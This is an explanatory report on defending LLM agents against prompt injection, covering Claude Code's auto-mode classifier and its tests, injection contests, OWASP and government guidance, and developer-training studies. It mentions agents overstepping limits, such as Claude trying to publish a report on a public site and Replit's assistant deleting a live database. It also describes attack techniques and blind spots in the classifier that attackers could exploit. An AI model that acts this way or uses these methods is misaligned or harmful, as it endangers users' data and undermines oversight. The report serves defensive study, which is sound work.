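Scanning is still useful. Few of the open-source agent projects that Dai and colleagues examined had any test for prompt injection, and a basic scan would at least catch an assistant that falls for the oldest attacks. A failed scan is also much more informative than a passed one, because it proves that a problem exists. A pass would be harder to misread if the scanner's report listed what it had not tried, such as attacks arriving through attachments.

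### From research groups to large suppliers

Larger companies have bought several of the start-ups that turned this research into products.

Invariant Labs spun off from the university ETH Zurich in 2024, and some of its staff helped write the six design patterns for safer agents. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought it in June 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities*, 2025). Invariant's main product, Guardrails, lets engineers add safeguards to an existing agent (Tech.eu, *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs for a new era*, 2025). Snyk has more than 4,500 customers, so the deal could bring the research to many developers who would never read a paper about it.

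Lakera sold both kinds of tool, a filter called Lakera Guard and a testing product called Lakera Red. AI experts from Google and Meta founded the company in 2021, according to ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*. In September 2025, the security company Check Point announced that it had agreed to buy Lakera (Check Point, 2025). *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* reports that the deal later closed. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives the $300 million price as an estimate and lists similar deals, including Cato Networks' purchase of Aim, the company that found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

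OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, though the deal had not yet closed. It planned to build Promptfoo's security scanner into Frontier, its platform for running business agents. Engineers using Frontier might then get tests they would not have known to look for.

These deals show that large suppliers expect customers to pay for such tools, but not that the tools work. Buyers' announcements are also advertising, and none of the published tests above covers the combined products. Ownership matters more for a scanner than for most software, because its job is to find faults, including any in its owner's products. More than 125,000 developers were using Promptfoo's free version by mid-2025, and its website lists teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. OpenAI has promised to keep that version open source, which would let outsiders check whether the scanner still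 tests OpenAI's models as hard as those of its competitors.

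## Protection switched on by the model company: Claude Code's auto mode

Engineers have to find, choose and install the filters and scanners that security companies sell. A model company can spare them this work by building protection into its product and turning it on for everyone. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and auto mode decides which of those actions to allow. If it works well, a developer who has never heard of prompt injection gets much the same protection as one who has studied it.

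### Why people stop reading permission requests

Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the developer to approve most actions that would change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. The developer can approve an action once or allow that kind of action from then on. A busy session can bring hundreds of these requests, usually while the developer is thinking about something else.

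Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests they think harder about a plan than about a command. They may also have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

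At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written a standing rule that allowed any Python command. In practice, this allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

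Security researchers call this approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request lacked the information the user needed to judge it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

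*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether teaching developers about security would make them check more carefully. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each command to watching the work as a whole. That could catch an agent that is straying from its task, but an injected command may finish before anyone steps in. As late as October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide whether to approve individual requests from coding agents.

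### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model, called the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation describe how it works:

1. When Claude fetches a web page or opens a file, a separate check scans the text for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning before Claude reads the text.
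2. When Claude proposes an action, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then approves actions that only read data and most edits inside the project folder.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier. It reads the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not the web page or Claude's explanations.
4. The classifier makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it wants to block the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning through it.
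5. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Suppose a file contains instructions for Claude to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never sees the file, so the attacker cannot address it directly. It sees only a command to upload passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the command. The reviewer in Google's Chrome agent works on a similar principle. Anthropic also hides Claude's explanations from the classifier, because a hijacked or overconfident agent might produce explanations that lead it to approve something dangerous.

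Hiding so much from the classifier limits what it can check. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user did not name, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

Auto mode addresses other dangers besides prompt injection. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for honest mistakes and for what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. In one internal case, a report failed to upload to a company drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, which would have leaked the report even though no attacker was involved.

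Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. By late November, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor.

Developers also have a reason to leave auto mode on, because it lets an agent work for hours without stopping. Many of the controls that IBM's developers described made their agents less useful. Anthropic reports that developers at its business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, though the most active developers may also have been the most likely to adopt it.

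### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company recruited for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it missed.

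The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, since testers approved most dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have seen no reason to worry because they were in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their employer's database.

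The experiment also did not measure how often auto mode blocks harmless work, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured wrongful blocks separately in March, using 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. That rate is low, but Anthropic's employees may use Claude Code differently from its customers.

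Real mistakes can also be harder to spot than a planted command. In March the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

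Anthropic wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August experiment compared auto mode with people who mostly click through approval prompts, which is the right comparison for a default setting. It provides little evidence about teams where an expert reviews every change to a live system. Anthropic still recommends human review for such high-stakes changes.

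Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

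### The test with 720 injection attempts

To test defenses against prompt injection, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own automatic reviewer.

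| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03% |

In the second row, Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. This is strong evidence that the models have improved, but the classifier had almost nothing left to stop, so the result is only weak evidence about how well it works. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made a much bigger difference to its model, though OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer after the test, so the current figures may be different.

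The attacks were not adaptive either. Their makers had refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them when they failed against the newer ones. Nasr and colleagues' tests showed that a score from such attacks can be a poor predictor of how well a defense resists an attacker who keeps adjusting. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

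There is a statistical limit too. The 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and repeating a scenario reveals less than trying a new one. Suppose that 4% of all such scenarios contained an attack that worked every time. The chance that 72 randomly chosen scenarios would include none of them is 0.96 multiplied by itself 72 times:

```
0.96^72 = 0.05
```

A perfect score would therefore still occur about one time in 20.

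Another evaluation, by the AI safety company Apollo Research, did adjust to auto mode. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had worked. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement carried over to attacks that Apollo had withheld, so the changes did more than fix the examples Anthropic had seen.

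### Replies from Willison and Rehberger

Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He imagined a software package whose instructions include installing a second package before running the tests. If the second package steals data, the agent's command still looks like ordinary setup work, and he was not sure how any version of auto mode could stop it.

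Willison (2026) recounted that within weeks of auto mode becoming the default, Johann Rehberger reported a way to get harmful code past it. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in isolation with restricted network access. A reader later objected that Rehberger's method was not strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed hostile instructions, and Willison agreed.

Better training may not be enough, because a model that ignored every hostile instruction could still run harmful code if it misjudged what the code would do. Isolation limits the damage whether the model follows a hostile instruction or misjudges the code, because the code can reach only the files and servers that the engineer has made available.

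Anthropic's advice is close to Rehberger's. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments when the feature launched, and the current documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Developers new to Claude Code get auto mode by default, but they may have to read the documentation to learn that they should also run it in an isolated environment.

### Will better models close the gap?

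Anthropic's results are part of a wider improvement. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and Willison thinks the leading companies' training has made attacks much harder. If this continues, application engineers might eventually be able to leave the problem to the model's supplier.

In Fernando Irarrázaval's email challenge, about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of Claude Opus 4.6 failed, which seems to support this hope. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first 4,000. His assistant, Fiu, had no defence besides the model and about 15 lines of instructions, which told it never to reveal a particular file or act on commands in emails. People pretended to be administrators, auditors and Fiu's future self. Crude attacks failed immediately, while fake support tickets and appeals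 to authority came closer to succeeding.

The challenge was easier for Fiu than a real attack might be. Most people made a single attempt, and Irarrázaval considers attacks that build up trust over several messages more dangerous. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked suspicious, and around the 500th it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise. It also never had a good reason to reveal the file, so it could refuse every request and still do its job, whereas a business assistant that refused every request to send a document would be useless.

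A much larger contest had a different outcome. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organisers worked with several model companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and with British and American government institutes. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

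Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 leaks. His newer model may explain part of the difference, but the contestants also had big advantages. They could read the conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind.

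Even so, successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so even the most resistant models were never safe from persistent attackers. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that succeeded against it also worked on every other model tested, between 44% and 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training is not enough and engineers also need designs that limit what an agent can do.

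The contest does give some support to the view that training helps. A model's resistance to attacks depended more on which company made it than on its general ability, which suggests that a company can improve resistance by working on it. All 13 models were also older than the ones Trajectory Labs tested.

### An argument that some attacks will always work

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that training cannot remove the whole problem, however good models get. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The stated approval is a claim rather than a hidden command, and the right response depends on whether it is true.

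Their argument compares two situations. In one, the head of department really did approve the refund. In the other, an attacker made the approval up. If the agent cannot check, it has exactly the same information in both, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*:

```
chance of paying the attacker          = p
chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 - p
```

An agent that pays 10% of the time will refuse 90% of genuine requests. No amount of intelligence can make both paying fake requests and refusing genuine ones rare, because the probabilities of these two errors always add up to 1.

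The mathematics is sound, but the proof does not show that such pairs of situations will always exist. An agent that can look up approvals in the company's records can tell these two apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that each method of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker could make, and that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents act more independently. This prediction is about how people will use agents, and engineers can influence the outcome by deciding which actions an agent may take on an unverified claim.

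They also tested the idea on an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. An attacking model read the assistant's system prompt and revised its attack emails after each failure, often by inventing an earlier message from the user. It eventually got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. When the researchers reused the best emails unchanged on GPT-5.4, 63.3% worked.

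These results are very different from Trajectory Labs' zero, but the tests had little in common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used older models, adapted their attacks, and counted any unauthorised email as a success, even a harmless confirmation. Their result shows that a model can become very good at spotting suspicious commands and still act on a plausible lie, but it does not predict how Opus 5 would do in auto mode.

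Further training will probably make hijacking rarer, and it may already have made simple attacks unprofitable against the best models. But a model cannot learn from training whether a particular manager approved a particular refund. The application has to supply that information or not take the action.

### What a model company cannot know

Coding is a relatively easy field for a protection like auto mode, because developers use many of the same commands. Anthropic can block an attempt to erase a project's history without knowing anything about the project, since almost nobody wants that to happen by accident, and it has written a long list of such rules. An email assistant's actions are harder to classify in advance, because sending a contract to an unfamiliar address may be what the user wants.

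Even in coding, the classifier initially trusts only the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it, and treats everything else as external. An administrator has to specify which storage, websites and services belong to the company. If the list is too short, auto mode blocks ordinary work. If it includes a service that outsiders can read, the classifier may let private data go there.

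Users can also state limits in conversation, such as telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces these limits, but it may lose them when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a rule that denies the action. Such a rule is a deterministic safeguard, like Google's safe database commands.

Other decisions stay with whoever sets up the agent. Anthropic says it does not audit the security of outside tools that people connect through the Model Context Protocol. A company that runs Claude Code's web sessions on its own computers is responsible for isolating them, restricting their network access and protecting the passwords they use for code repositories.

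Engineers who build products with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit based on Claude Code, do not get auto mode by default. If they choose no mode, the software blocks any action that needs approval. This default is secure, but a product that blocks too much will not work, so the engineer has to turn on auto mode or decide which actions to allow. Someone in a hurry could write a rule that allows every command, which auto mode would ignore but Manual mode would keep in force.

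Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show how much the engineer's knowledge of the business can add. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked an assistant to do an authorised task and also to send an outsider a message that its user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and the older GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the instructions added that outside messages needed the user's approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. Only someone who knows the business could have added that rule, and an engineer with that knowledge can also enforce it in the code that sends the mail.

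## Guidance documents and training: what developers read and what they learn

The people who know a business well enough to set an assistant's rules may not know that text in an email can hijack the assistant. Standards bodies, governments and model companies publish guidance for them, and employers and universities offer training. Engineers have plenty to read, but there is much less evidence that reading it or taking a course changes the code they write.

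### What the guidance tells engineers to do

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks and suggests remedies for each. The third edition, published on 4 August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first. OWASP (2026) reports that it was downloaded more than 10,000 times in 48 hours.

Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the central advice is to assume hostile text will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. The remedies for "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third, are to give an agent fewer tools and to give each tool fewer functions and permissions. An engineer could start right away by deleting the tool for sending mail from an email assistant that only needs to write summaries. If the assistant also drafts replies, a tool that saves drafts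 is enough.

The ranking could mislead a reader in a hurry, though. The image leaks that researchers kept finding in commercial assistants belong under "improper output handling", which fell from fifth place to tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, notes that OWASP widened this entry to cover software that automatically loads outside files named in a model's answer. An engineer who works down the ranking and stops at number five will miss this problem, even though allowing files to load only from approved servers largely solves it.

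In December 2025, OWASP (2025) added a separate list of risks for agentic applications, which introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* recommends using the list for threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) before any agent goes live. According to Invicti, the older list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that takes actions. Both lists apply to an email assistant that sends messages, so its engineer has 20 entries to read.

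Governments have addressed the same subject for a broader audience. On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined Australia's cyber security centre and others in releasing guidance on agents (NSA, 2026). The other partners were CISA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) covers risks from privileges, configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. In one of its examples, a phishing email causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

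The Australian Cyber Security Centre summarises the advice as introducing agents gradually, keeping them to low-risk tasks, and enforcing strict privileges, monitoring and human oversight. Much of this is for managers, since engineers seldom decide which tasks a company gives an agent. GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* picks out two recommendations that engineers can act on directly, setting a clear hierarchy of instructions and giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys and certificates.

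These two recommendations offer different kinds of protection. A model learns an instruction hierarchy in training and may not follow it, as Ye and colleagues' experiments showed, whereas an identity is implemented in ordinary code. If the email assistant has its own account instead of using the user's, an administrator can give that account fewer rights, and the logs will show which messages the assistant sent. A hijacked assistant could still misuse whatever rights it has, so a separate identity helps only if somebody also restricts those rights.

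*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers AI systems from design to disposal. Its 13 principles include evaluating threats, tracking assets, documenting prompts and monitoring the system's behaviour. An earlier version also had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a company could track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. For each principle, ETSI indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible, which should reduce the confusion over who secures what.

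The ETSI standard is not a good introduction to prompt injection. Its opening paragraphs mention indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from other software. But its glossary has no entry for prompt injection, although it defines data poisoning and model inversion, two older attacks on machine learning. Engineers who want implementation examples have to consult a separate ETSI report.

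The standard may have more influence through customers. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as a shared baseline for vendors, the firms that integrate their products and the organisations that run them. ETSI has published a guide to assessing whether a system conforms, so a buyer could ask for proof that it does. The developers interviewed at IBM ranked a risk higher when clients cared about it.

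Model companies' documentation is the most specific, because it describes the tools an engineer is already using. OpenAI's guide *Safety in building agents* tells engineers not to insert untrusted text into the developer message, which takes priority over the user's message. It also recommends passing data between steps in fixed fields instead of free text, and keeping approvals on for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Fixed fields are the strongest of these measures, because ordinary code can reject anything that doesn't fit, much as the controller does in Willison's two-model pattern.

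Such documentation often gives no guidance on the hardest design decision. Anthropic's warning about its web-fetching tool, for example, advises against combining untrusted input with sensitive data, but many products need to do this, including Anthropic's own chat application. The warning can alert engineers to the danger, but they still need a design that makes the combination acceptable.

Here is how an engineer might apply each source to the email assistant.

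| Source | What to do first | What remains to work out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | Remove the sending tool, or let it only save drafts | Which of the other risks matter for this product |
| OWASP's agentic list | Trace how a hostile email could lead to a harmful action | How much autonomy the assistant needs |
| The six agencies' guidance | Give the assistant its own account and start with a low-risk mailbox | Which rights that account should have |
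| ETSI's standard | Record the prompts, data and tools, and who is responsible for each | Which controls to build |
| Model companies' documentation | Keep email text out of the developer message and turn on approvals | How to handle a product that needs a combination the company warns against |

The sources agree on the main advice, which is to limit what an agent can do. This is a big improvement on 2023. In December of that year, Meta released Purple Llama, a set of tools and documents for people building on its Llama models. Willison told RedMonk that its 27-page guide mentioned prompt injection only once and wrongly defined it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which describes jailbreaking. None of the tools dealt with prompt injection either, and he suspected that Meta left it out because the company did not know how to fix it.

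An engineer who relied on that definition might have tested whether an assistant would write something offensive, but not whether an email could make it forward a contract. Meta understood the problem much better by October 2025, when it published its Agents Rule of Two. But old documents stay online, and a newcomer may not know which ones to trust.

### Many warnings, fewer recorded attacks

For the 2026 list, OWASP compared its contributors' votes with recorded incidents for the first time. Invicti reports that the team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten.

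OWASP attributes the low count to the fact that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and concludes that the defences are working, but the low count doesn't show that. Attackers may not have tried injection very often, or victims may not have noticed it. Some attacks may also have been recorded by their result, so that a stolen contract counted as a disclosure of sensitive information. There is also little sign that most teams fight injection hard, since Dai and colleagues rarely found tests for it.

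The record's count of 7,714 incidents is also a poor measure of harm because vulnerability databases contain flaws that researchers reported before any criminal used them.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. The developers interviewed in China and at IBM had also worried a lot about wrong answers, so they were closer than OWASP's voters to the record of how often things go wrong. They could still be underestimating prompt injection, because an attacker can choose the most damaging moment and target, whereas a model's mistakes are not aimed at anyone. But an engineer who has fixed dozens of wrong answers and never seen an injection has an understandable reason to doubt the official ranking.

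An OWASP report from June 2026 gives a more alarming impression. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes OWASP's survey of 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. Five of the projects had the most security advisories, which are public notices about flaws.

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
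| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

A popular project attracts more researchers, and an open one publishes more of what they find, so the figures do not show that n8n is the least safe of the five. The counts also include problems other than prompt injection.

The article's headline is stronger than its evidence. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its agentic list, but this is a judgement about how attacks can happen and does not show that prompt injection caused most of the recorded failures. It is therefore compatible with the low count in August.

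Some of the worst cases in the June report didn't depend on prompt injection. In March 2026 an automated attacker stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, and released versions with a backdoor. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and no attacker was involved.

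OWASP's lesson from the Replit case is that the permissions that let the assistant delete the database by accident would also have let an attacker delete it through an injection. This may be the best way to persuade engineers who doubt that anyone will attack them, because limiting an agent's permissions to prevent accidents also protects against attackers.

The report also shows how a sensible recommendation, keeping a list of approved commands, can fail. Cursor, a coding tool, let users list commands that the agent could run without asking. Researchers found that an attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that a normally harmless command on the list, such as `git branch`, ran the attacker's code with Cursor's automatic approval. An engineer following a checklist could record that the product has such a list without asking what else might change what the approved commands do.

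### Do documents change code?

Download counts measure how many people obtained a document. To find out whether documents affect code, researchers have to give developers different information and compare the code they write. Acar, Backes and colleagues did this in *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), a year before the same group's experiment on encryption libraries.

In one study, 54 Android developers, some students and some professionals, wrote code for security and privacy tasks under a time limit. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only books, another only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and the last any source they liked. The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the groups using the official documentation or books. But the official documentation group produced significantly less working code than the Stack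 Overflow group.

Participants opened 139 Stack Overflow threads during the study, and only 17% of these contained secure code. Many answers apparently got the program running without making it safe. A developer with a deadline may never notice that code is insecure, though they notice immediately when it doesn't run.

The experiment is good evidence that the source a developer uses matters. It does not show that publishing a better document would have the same effect, because the researchers controlled what people read. In ordinary work developers choose what to read, and most of those Zhang and colleagues interviewed rarely looked at formal documentation before adding an outside service. Guidance on agents would probably have more effect if it included code engineers could copy and run, making the safe option also the fastest.

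Another group of experiments tested the effect of simply asking developers for security. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked developers to write the code that registers users on a website. Safe code has to scramble each password so that a thief who copies the database can't easily recover the password. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), the researchers told 20 computer science students to store the passwords securely and gave another 20 the same task without that instruction.

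| Group | Students who attempted a secure solution |
|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 14 of 20 |
| Not told | 2 of 20 |

None of the students in the second group stored the passwords securely. Some said they would have done better if they had been working for a company, so the researchers tested this. In 2019 they hired 43 freelance developers online for a similar job, and the freelancers also tended to store passwords securely only when asked. In a study the following year, developers employed at German companies did better than the students and the freelancers, but asking for secure storage still made a significant difference.

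The instruction did not explain how to protect a password. Many of the students who received it found a method or already knew one, so those who did not receive it mainly lacked a reason to think about protection. This fits Finifter and Wagner's finding that professional teams often knew a defence but applied it inconsistently.

In *Less Is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code that contained security flaws. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a flaw as those who were not. Also giving reviewers a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in that code. This casts doubt on the value of publishing such lists, although the researchers did not test a checklist on its own, which might have reminded people to think about security.

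These experiments suggest that a manager could improve security considerably by adding a security requirement to a task description. This is harder with prompt injection. A developer told to "store passwords securely" can look up an accepted method in a few minutes, but one told to "prevent prompt injection" may add a sentence telling the model to ignore commands in emails and think the problem is solved. A requirement that describes the result, such as "no email may cause the assistant to write to a stranger", would be more useful because it points the developer to the code that sends mail.

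All these experiments also took place before coding assistants came into wide use. An engineer today may never open the documentation or Stack Overflow, because an assistant writes the code. The assistant might follow the official advice or repeat an insecure answer from a forum. A request for security might also work better than it did with students, since a team can put it in standing instructions that the assistant reads every time. The older results don't show which of these effects is larger.

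### Learning by attacking

Some training lets people carry out the attacks themselves. In Gandalf, a free online game from Lakera, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Each level adds a defence, such as a check that blocks replies containing the password, and players usually get round it by asking the chatbot to spell the password out or give a rhyme for it.

The game is an enjoyable way to learn that filters can fail, but it leaves out much of what an application engineer needs. The player is the user, so the game does not show how a stranger can attack through an email, and the chatbot has no tools to misuse. The best defence is to keep the password away from the model, which an engineer can do in a real product but which would make the game pointless. OWASP advises keeping such secrets out of all hidden instructions, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security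 risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP.

In Tensor Trust, a game built by academic researchers, players defend as well as attack. They protect an imaginary bank account by writing text that surrounds the attacker's message in the model's input. This gives them some practice in defence, but only with the least dependable method, since they cannot restrict a tool or check an action in code.

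Capture-the-flag exercises are a more formal version of such games. Participants solve a security puzzle to obtain a piece of text, the flag, that proves they succeeded. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tried two such exercises with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Both exercises used models that learn from what users type, so the subject was closer to data poisoning than to prompt injection.

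In the easier exercise, students had to type sentences into a program until it could classify six test sentences with at least 80% confidence. In the harder one, they had to corrupt the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it stopped recognising orders for a popular cookie. They had 15 minutes for each exercise. Twelve students solved the easier one, and none solved the harder one.

This result is weaker evidence for training than it may seem. Most students solved the exercise that asked them to train a model properly, but nobody completed the one that required an attack. Afterwards, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. They were slightly less enthusiastic about the exercises as a way to learn about security.

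The students were also unlike most application engineers. The researchers had advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, ten of the 15 specialised in information security, and nearly all had done such exercises before. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers asked the students for their opinions but did not look at any code they wrote.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning. They mostly relied on social media such as X and LinkedIn to keep up with attacks on models, and none mentioned using capture-the-flag exercises for this. Many wanted technical training for machine-learning engineers.

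The researchers report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. But according to the paper's appendix, they asked whether people agree that "machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem". Someone could agree strongly without being worried about attacks. Unless the appendix is wrong, the survey does not support the claim, and 12 people would be too few to settle it anyway.

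### Learning at work

Engineers also learn about security from coworkers. For *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 professional developers about how they learned and what motivated them. The participants averaged about nine years' experience and described 15 North American companies. The researchers presented early findings in 2018, so the interviews concern ordinary software, but the same kinds of companies now build LLM products.

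Most participants had taken compulsory security training when they started their jobs. It usually covered general topics such as passwords and phishing, and only three described introductory training on the security of software they would write. Participants found formal training useful but preferred to learn while working on their own code. One said reviewers came to her desk and drew on a board to explain what she had done wrong, because reading a book about it would be "so much painful".

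One participant's former employer had set up a "security council" of in-house experts. The council told developers about issues to consider, and developers consulted it when a design might affect security. An engineer working on the email assistant, for example, might bring the council a plan to let it forward attachments. A specialist could then ask who can add text to the model's input and where the attachments can be sent, before anyone had written the code.

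The specialists can learn from these conversations too. A product manager told Assal and colleagues that after a good review, the developers understand the application's security better and the security team understands better how developers build applications. Specialists working on agents often lack this understanding of development, and may recommend removing a tool without knowing why customers need it. Another participant described testers who knew nothing about the code and reported only that it had failed, which taught the developers very little and caused resentment.

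Specialists are scarce, however, even at Google, so most companies could not place one in every product team. A council lets a few experts advise more teams, but it depends on engineers recognising which plans need review, and an engineer who thinks of an email as harmless text will not ask for one.

Knowledge did not always lead to action either. Assal and colleagues found developers who thought security was important but neglected it because their teams lacked time or because they considered it somebody else's job. One said people would blame him less for a bad security decision than for a bug that stopped the product from working. Teaching this developer about prompt injection would not change his employer's incentives.

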